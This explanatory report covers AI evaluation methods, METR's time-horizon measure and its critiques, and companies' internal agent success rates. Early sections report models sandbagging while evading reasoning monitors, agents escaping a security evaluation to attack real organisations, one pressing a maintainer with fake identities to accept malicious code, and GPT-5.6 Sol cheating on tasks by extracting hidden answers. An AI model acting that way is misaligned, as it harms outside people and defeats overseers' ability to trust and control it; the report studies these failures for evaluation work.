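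Testers can read a model's written reasoning to find out how often awareness of being tested affects a result. OpenAI looks for passages about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the method may be getting less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide this, it was able to escape detection. This is also a problem for capability tests, because a model that deliberately fails them looks harmless.

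Another approach is to make the test more like real use. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model. These tasks probably contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented scenarios do, although employees of an AI company are not typical users. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

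### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, agents in several evaluations attacked real targets. Some of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet.

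AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in one of the institute's own exercises, in which seven models attempted a security challenge in 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the machines. They stopped the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions.

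In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The agent had written that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it apparently treated the developers there as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

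Mistakes in the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its task. The instructions named the networks it could attack, but OpenAI notes that they did not explain how it could use the internet. AISI also had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. These errors do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. An earlier test had already given AISI a warning. A configuration error had made that test impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

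Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) contained unauthorised actions, as did one of Sol's 35. These counts don't give dependable rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and account details in public, and later agents found and used them. The usual confidence interval for 9 out of 43 would therefore be wrong.

Since then, AISI has begun to restrict internet access, add live monitoring and check that every task has a legitimate solution. A sealed network is safer but less realistic, and a model may find it easier to recognise as a test. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. It also regards past incidents as useful material for new tests, though such tests can find only the kinds of failure already seen.

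### The release that OpenAI shelved

Test results can also stop a release. OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico links the decision to the behaviour that AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, but the decision was based on OpenAI's own tests of a different model.

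OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September, although AISI's pre-release tests had found unrequested attacks, and relied on its safeguards to block them. To tell whether GPT-6.1 behaved worse or OpenAI had become stricter after a summer of incidents, outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests and the failure rate OpenAI was willing to accept. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 does show that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch because of a conduct test. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

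### Who runs the tests, and who can check them

Developers can test a model throughout its training and read all of its reasoning, but they also profit from releasing it. A government institute has no product to sell and can compare rival companies' models under the same conditions. However, AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so it depends on the companies for access. For example, it did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and left both out of part of its study of cheating.

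The model or its safeguards can also change after the outside tests, as with the two versions of Mythos Preview. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes another case. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration before the launch, so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked. An outside test of safeguards is most useful if it covers the version that customers will get and the evaluator has enough time to repeat it after a change.

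Other researchers can't repeat AISI's tests as they could rerun GSM8K. They would need the simulated networks, which AISI has reason to keep out of training data, and models without their usual filters, which companies give only to trusted testers. They can recalculate the intervals from published counts and read the extracts AISI has released from the agents' reasoning. For anything else, they have to rely on a second organisation with similar access. None has yet checked the 29.2% figure, though Irregular's results support AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is much more capable than Sol. AISI has also said it will work with METR on an independent review of the July incident.

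## METR's time horizon: measuring progress by the length of tasks

AISI conveyed the difficulty of The Last Ones by estimating that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. METR uses times like this to measure AI progress. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

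Most benchmarks can separate models only within a narrow range of ability, so they can't track progress over many years. A scale of task length that runs from seconds to months can measure the models of 2019 as well as this year's. Task length is also a familiar idea, which helps explain why people share METR's chart so widely and so often misread it.

### From a set of tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, all scored by a program. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for the computer). Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. In one nine-minute task, the model has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to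 work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and then convert it. Seven of the tasks are research problems in machine learning that take eight hours each.

To find out how long the tasks take, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Failed attempts don't affect the length, and on the two suites with the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers used their own estimates.

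Each model then attempts each task about eight times. If a task has a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, the researchers choose a threshold that represents human performance and count anything below it as a failure. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so the researchers group them into families and weight each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine then counts three times as much as a task with no variants, instead of nine times.

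The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which describes how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so the chance of success is one half whatever the value of β.

Finally, the researchers plot the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. A straight line on such a scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

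horizon after d days = starting horizon × 2^(d/D)

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon's doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

The researchers calculated that interval by redrawing the task families, tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and refitting the curves and the line each time. Errors in the models' horizons tend to go in the same direction, because a sample that happens to contain easy tasks makes every model look better. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any single model.

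METR's researchers also read failed runs to see what had improved. In 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, the most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed (12 runs). In 32 failures by o1, a later OpenAI model, this happened only twice, and the most common fault was giving up too early (16 runs). The later model's failures were on harder tasks, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but they fit the researchers' view that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes.

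### What a horizon of 289 minutes means

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers determine the whole curve. At the 80% point, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, so

(27/289)^β = 1/4, which gives β ≈ 0.585

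For a one-hour task, (60/289)^0.585 is about 0.40, so the chance of success is 1/1.40, or 71%. It is 43% for an eight-hour task and 28% for a 24-hour task. The curve falls so slowly that no particular length separates the tasks Opus 4.5 can do from those it can't.

A 50% chance of success at a given length is also a poor guide to how a model will do on any single task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the organisation publishes its estimates, reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a horizon, like any average, combines the two patterns of failure that the Princeton study separated.

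The hours in a five-hour horizon measure the difficulty of the task, though people often think they measure how long the model can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write code in one go. Testers can't create a long task by adding short ones together. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is still a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share the work. METR looks for tasks like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier ones.

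### Doubling times that depend on the tasks and the period

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to software that AISI developed, and this move had only a small effect on the results.

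The horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and its 95% interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The models were the same, so nearly all of this change came from the choice of tasks and from chance.

The new estimates are lower for older models and higher for newer ones, which makes the trend steeper. Between GPT-4's November 2023 version and Opus 4.5, released about two years later, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old estimates, or once every 143 days. On the new estimates, it doubled 6.5 times, or once every 113 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

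The starting year has an even larger effect than the set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

In the first row, the figure for Time Horizon 1.1 relies on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. The 89-day figure in the last row is based on few models, since Time Horizon 1.1 included only 11 models in total that were the best available when released.

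Forecasts depend heavily on which row is used. Suppose Opus 4.5's 320 minutes lay exactly on the trend when the model came out in November 2025. A horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, is five doublings longer. A model would reach it in the summer of 2028 if the horizon doubled every 196 days, or in February 2027 if it doubled every 89 days. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031 and warned that the trend might change.

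On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in curve fitting. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 131-day rate, so the correction made little difference to the trend. The figures in the table date from before the correction.

### Too few tasks that the models fail

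By then, the more serious problem was that the best models could do most of the tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. This was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier, and many people took it as a sign that progress was speeding up. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

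METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. If a model succeeds on many of the longest tasks, the results set a lower limit on its horizon, but above that limit many curves fit the results equally well. Suppose success falls with length as slowly as it did for Opus 4.5. A model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 40% of 24-hour tasks, and a model with a 24-hour horizon 50%. With 31 independent tasks, the margin of error for a success rate near 50% is about 18 percentage points either way. Even if all 31 of METR's long tasks took 24 hours, they would be too few on their own to tell the two models apart.

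In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR tests as many notable models as its staff can manage, but by that summer it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The same runs gave three very different time horizons, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

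| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The rule matters so much because the longest tasks have the most influence on where the curve crosses 50%. If those runs count as failures, the curve drops within the range of the tasks. If they count as successes, it hardly drops, so the crossing point lies far beyond the longest task. If METR leaves them out, several of the most informative long tasks have no results, and the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

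Each rule for scoring the runs in which Sol cheated needs an extra assumption to show how long a task Sol could complete honestly. Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol would have failed without cheating, although it may have cheated because that was easier. Leaving them out assumes that Sol was no more likely to cheat on the tasks it found hardest. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for skill at breaking tests, which the tasks aren't supposed to measure. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings. That is between 13 and 20 months of progress at the rates METR measured for models since 2024 and since 2023.

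METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. That judgement may well be right, but because it relies on the trend, it can't also be evidence that the trend has continued. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but also that readers should not mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

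### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

Critics dispute METR's choice of people and tasks, its use of time to measure difficulty, and the 50% threshold. Some of these objections affect the level of the horizons, others the speed at which they grow, and a few affect both. If every true horizon is F times shorter than METR's estimate, the line on the logarithmic chart moves down but keeps its slope. Models then reach any given horizon later than the chart suggests, by

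delay = D × log₂ F

With a doubling time of 131 days, even if measured horizons are ten times too long, models would reach a given horizon only about 14 months later than measured. But if the error grows as tasks get longer, newer models' horizons are overstated more than older ones', and the true trend is slower than the measured one.

*Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, accuses METR of basing its task times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals, but accepts that they knew far less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. It compares them to new employees or freelancers.

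Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving contractors a few jobs from METR's own codebase. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Models succeeded about as often as one would predict from the contractors' times, and less often than one would predict from the maintainers' times. On this evidence, a job that takes a newcomer five hours may take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour, so an agent with a five-hour horizon would save an experienced team much less than five hours on such a job.

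If the ratio were the same for tasks of every length, the trend would keep its slope, and with a doubling time of 131 days the delay would be between 10 and 18 months. But familiarity may help more on long tasks than on short ones. Knowing the codebase can't save much time on a one-minute question, though it may save days on a job that would otherwise begin with a week of reading. The trend in maintainers' time would then be slower than METR's. The experiment was too small to measure this.

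Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people have probably distorted a trend before. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, are too short, especially for the easier problems. That would make early models' horizons appear too short and the growth since then appear too fast.

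METR's long tasks could produce the opposite error. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and METR estimated the times for the other 26. If those estimates were double the true times, the newest models' horizons might be overstated by up to a factor of two, while GPT-4's would hardly change. Correcting this would remove at most one of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Growth would still be exponential, but the doubling time would rise from 113 days to at most about 133.

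**Time as a measure of difficulty.** In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks, which include a payment system that took experts almost 24 hours to write. They object to measuring a problem's difficulty by the time a person needs for it, because a problem that takes people a long time can be easy for a computer, and one that people solve quickly can be hard for it.

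The data give this objection some support. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The two statisticians let the data determine the shape instead:

log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β × f(log t)

P is the chance of success, α is the model's ability and f is a curve shared by all models. They tested both formulas on results they had kept out of the fitting, and theirs predicted those results better than METR's.

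The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most lengths, so human time is generally a good guide to difficulty. But the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning a half-hour task is not much harder for a model than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best models' horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, so METR's chart may exaggerate progress in that period compared with later periods. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the overall exponential growth.

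Witkin also argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to support conclusions about real work, and he notes that METR itself listed the differences. A program must be able to score every task, so few require judgement about what a good result would be. The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and its mistakes rarely have severe consequences.

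METR replies with evidence from its longer tasks, which Kwa and colleagues rated on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, so their horizons for messy work are shorter. But success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is reasonable evidence that moderate messiness doesn't change the trend in horizons. It doesn't cover work that a program can't score, since METR had no such tasks.

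Time horizons are also shorter when maintainers, rather than automatic tests, score the work. In METR's study of SWE-bench patches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests but only about 8 minutes according to maintainers, as reported in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The evidence that horizons also grow more slowly by maintainers' standards was much weaker. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that horizons are shorter and grow more slowly in real use.

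**The 50% threshold.** When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a model that fails half the time is not reliable. He added that the tasks were too easy only for a 50% threshold, and that there was still plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%.

METR answers that the threshold changes the level but hardly affects the trend. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for 50% horizons. Opus 4.5 fit this pattern less well. Its 80% horizon on the original tasks was nearly 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon and, according to The Decoder, about the same as that of older models. At the 80% threshold, then, the model showed little progress, even though it set a record at 50%. But one model is weak evidence against a trend,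 especially when the estimates are so uncertain.

Time horizons at higher success rates are hard to measure. The fitted curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 95% horizon at about two minutes and its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but these numbers depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR says a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be much more sensitive to faulty tasks. For example, if the scorer for one task in a hundred rejects correct solutions, even a perfect model scores 99%.

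People don't reach such thresholds on METR's tasks either. The contractors succeeded in about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, although some may have given up where an agent would have submitted a wrong answer. So 50% is not an absurdly low standard for comparing models with people, but anyone who wants to delegate work without checking it needs a much higher one.

Marcus also objects that the chart covers only software. He doubts that Mythos Preview could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. METR agrees that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

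### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

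The new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, and their lengths are estimates, partly because measuring them would be expensive. In the earlier version, about four people attempted each task that METR timed. If four people each spent a working month on one task, at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first programming trial, it would cost about $100,000. If only half of the attempts succeeded, as in the original study, METR would have to pay for eight attempts to get four usable times.

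Longer tasks raise the ceiling, so the success curve can again drop within the range of task lengths tested. But they also make the newest models' horizons depend more on estimates of how long tasks take people, and an error in those estimates would affect the trend as well as the level. Someone who has never seen a particular month-long job done can easily misjudge its length by a factor of two. Such errors hardly matter for ranking models, since all the models face the same tasks, but they can affect the calculated doubling time as much as the choice of starting year does.

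The open-ended tasks address Witkin's complaint about automatic scoring more directly. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Both tasks involve judgements that AI researchers routinely make, such as whether an experiment is worth running or whether an argument is sound. Neither has an answer that a program can look up. Developers have made much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best when a computer can quickly check each attempt, and is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to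 become clear. If this is the main reason for the weak results, models could score better on METR's software tasks without gaining better judgement.

The zero for evaluation design may show less than it seems to. A useful evaluation has to be new, and the judges design evaluations for a living, so they probably expected work closer to an experienced colleague's than a contractor's. We can't tell how bad the result is without knowing how often the same judges would find a human stranger's design useful. In METR's study of code patches, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. The zero would also be weak evidence if the judges saw only a few designs, just as a few safety tests without a failure are weak evidence that a system is safe.

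A score of zero can't show a trend either, since models may be getting closer to a useful design without any of them producing one. The argument-scoring task is more informative because models can approach human performance gradually. Sayash Kapoor, one of the leaders of the Princeton study, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Repeating the two tasks on later models would show whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding, or at the same pace from a lower level, as success on METR's messier software tasks did.

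## Records of real use: research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

METR has to design its tasks, find out how long they take people and write a scorer for each. An AI company can also go through records of the real work its staff give agents every day and count how often the agent did what the person asked. OpenAI and Google both published success rates of this kind in the autumn of 2026. The rates are far lower than you would expect from benchmark results for tasks of the same length, and the writer Ramez Naam has used them to argue that charts like METR's are badly misleading.

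### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, covers tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks if it could not find out what had happened or if the classification was uncertain. It also left out chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

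Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result. Suppose 40 requests out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear. The published rate would be 40 out of 80, or 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. An AI judge may also grade too generously, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects. OpenAI's judge had the advantage of information about what happened afterwards, but no outsider has checked its decisions.

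The records cover only work that people chose to give to agents. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text that agents produced, so the success rates provide very little evidence about models' research judgement, which was weak in METR's November tests.

In the September post, a task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one intervention. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Such a system works under human direction, possibly a good deal of it, and can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

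OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), extended the figures to October and gave the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes these as tasks completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
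| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Because of this change, the charts from the two posts can't be read as one continuous line. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 22 of them with a person's help, the success rate is 40% when helped tasks count as successes and 18% when they don't. The March and October rates in the table both come from the November post, so they avoid this problem.

The increases are unlikely to be due to chance. The rate rose 23 points in the first row and 22 points in the second. Even if each rate were based on only 50 independent tasks, the margins of error for these rises would be about 18 and 16 points.

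The November post also reports that agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

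### What Google published

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* lists some internal uses that Google highlighted, such as moving projects with more than 800,000 lines of code to another programming language. These examples show what agents have managed at least once, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how often they failed.

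Google also published a chart of success by task length, much like OpenAI's, with the release. It covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although agents are automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. The report is 217 pages long, and the blogger thezvi complained in his review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, that he often could not tell what its scores meant.

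### How Naam gets from minutes to hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He compares these times with the horizons that benchmarks would predict for the companies' models and finds a 41-fold gap for Google and a 33-fold gap for OpenAI.

The predicted horizons come from a rule of thumb. On METR's chart for 80% success, Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of four hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark scores into one number, and among the models METR had tested, every 5 points on the index corresponded to about a doubling of the 80% horizon. If we take Mythos Preview as the starting point, a model that scores d points higher would have

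80% horizon ≈ 4 hours × 2^(d/5)

Naam's gaps imply a horizon of about 9 hours for OpenAI (33 × 16 minutes) and 6 hours for Google (41 × 9 minutes). By this formula, models with those horizons would be about 6 and 3 points above Mythos Preview. Naam also reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models. Unless Todd's figure is for a lower success rate, the two extrapolations differ by a factor of about four.

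The 16-minute figure for OpenAI is also partly Naam's own estimate, because he raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so a similar correction for Google would narrow the 41-fold gap.

OpenAI reports success for bands of task length, so finding the exact length at which agents succeed 80% of the time requires a curve. A rough version needs only the four rates in the table. Suppose every task in the shorter band takes 2.8 hours and every task in the longer band 5.7 hours, which are the geometric midpoints. METR's logistic formula then gives these horizons:

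| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes by coincidence, because his includes an upward adjustment and this one does not. In the table, the doubling time depends heavily on the success rate chosen. At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's 131 days for models released since 2023, while at 80% it would take about 18 months to double. Naam's claim that progress at OpenAI has been much slower than forecast concerns the 80% horizon between June and October.

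The 80% horizon is also much less certain than the 50% horizon. Both bands cover tasks far longer than 16 minutes, so the estimate depends on the slope between two success rates. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, almost double the March figure, while the 50% horizon would move by only about 5 minutes. OpenAI would need about 2,200 independent tasks to measure a rate near 35% to within 2 points. Success rates for shorter tasks would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon than this rough curve does.

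### Does the gap show that benchmarks exaggerate?

Part of the gap exists because Naam compared an extrapolation with a measurement. If he had used the four-hour figure from METR's chart, the gaps would be 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. Those figures are probably too low, because the models that OpenAI's staff used in October were probably better than Mythos Preview.

Another part may come from whose time the companies estimated. METR's experiment with its own codebase showed that people who know a project can be many times faster than contractors. Naam accepts that the difference may be as much as tenfold. That could explain most of each gap, although he argues that the gaps are too large for it to explain. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, dividing by ten leaves a gap of 3.3 for OpenAI, and the same correction leaves 4.1 for Google. If the estimates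 assume a newcomer, the correction doesn't apply. OpenAI doesn't specify which, referring only to the time "a human would take".

Impossible requests have a large effect at high success rates. If a share u of requests could not succeed whatever the agent did, its success rate on the others is

adjusted rate = recorded rate / (1 − u)

If one request in ten is impossible, an agent that succeeds on 72% of all requests has succeeded on 80% of the possible ones. On the rough October curve, this correction alone would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 32. If one request in five is impossible, the horizon would be 56 minutes. Naam says that the uncertainty in his adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much. The predicted 9 hours is still more than nine times as long as 56 minutes, so impossible requests would have to be very common for this correction alone to close the gap.

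Ambiguous requests are harder to deal with. When a manager asks someone to "find out why the run is slow", part of the job is to work out which run and how slow is too slow. METR's automatically scored tasks leave out most of this work. Removing every ambiguous request from OpenAI's records would make them more like a benchmark and less like the work Naam wants to measure. But a request may be so unclear that an experienced colleague would also have failed. The fairest way to allow for this would be to give people a sample of the same requests and count how often they succeed.

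Naam is right that the companies' records describe research work more directly than METR's benchmark does. The records are good evidence that an agent with a benchmark horizon of several hours can't be trusted to finish most real requests of that length on its own. The size of the gap is much less certain, because plausible corrections could reduce the 33-fold gap to a small multiple. A constant gap would only delay progress, since, as Naam notes, even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings. His argument against the forecasts therefore depends mainly on his claim that the gap is growing.

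### A better model with a lower score

Naam has to compare different months to show that the gap is growing, but the requests also differed between those months. OpenAI's September post reports that staff handed over more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. Suppose staff make 100 requests in spring and 100 in autumn, all of about the same length. The success rates in this example are invented, though the autumn rates are close to those OpenAI reported for these two kinds of work.

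| Kind of task | Spring requests | Spring success | Autumn requests | Autumn success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 80 | 60% | 40 | 80% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 20 | 10% | 60 | 25% |
| All | 100 | 50% | 100 | 47% |

The autumn model is better at both kinds of task, by 20 and 15 points, yet its overall success rate is 3 points lower. The overall rate is an average of the separate rates, weighted by how often people make each kind of request:

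overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

For each kind of request, w is its share of all requests and p is its success rate. With the spring mix of requests, the autumn model would have scored 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 25%, or 69%. The improvement in the model therefore raised the overall success rate by 19 points, and the harder mix lowered it by 22.

Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, solves only part of this problem. If people move from one-hour tasks to six-hour tasks, that alone does not lower the success rate for the longer band. But the mix of work within a band can still change, and OpenAI's success rates range from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work.

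Staff also have good reason to hand over harder work as agents become easier to use. If a task takes a person three hours, and handing it over and checking the result takes 15 minutes, delegation saves time on average whenever the agent's chance of success is above about 8%. A researcher who follows this rule will send the agent many tasks that it will probably fail. According to OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, which was 62% more than in September. The mix of requests probably changed while use grew so quickly.

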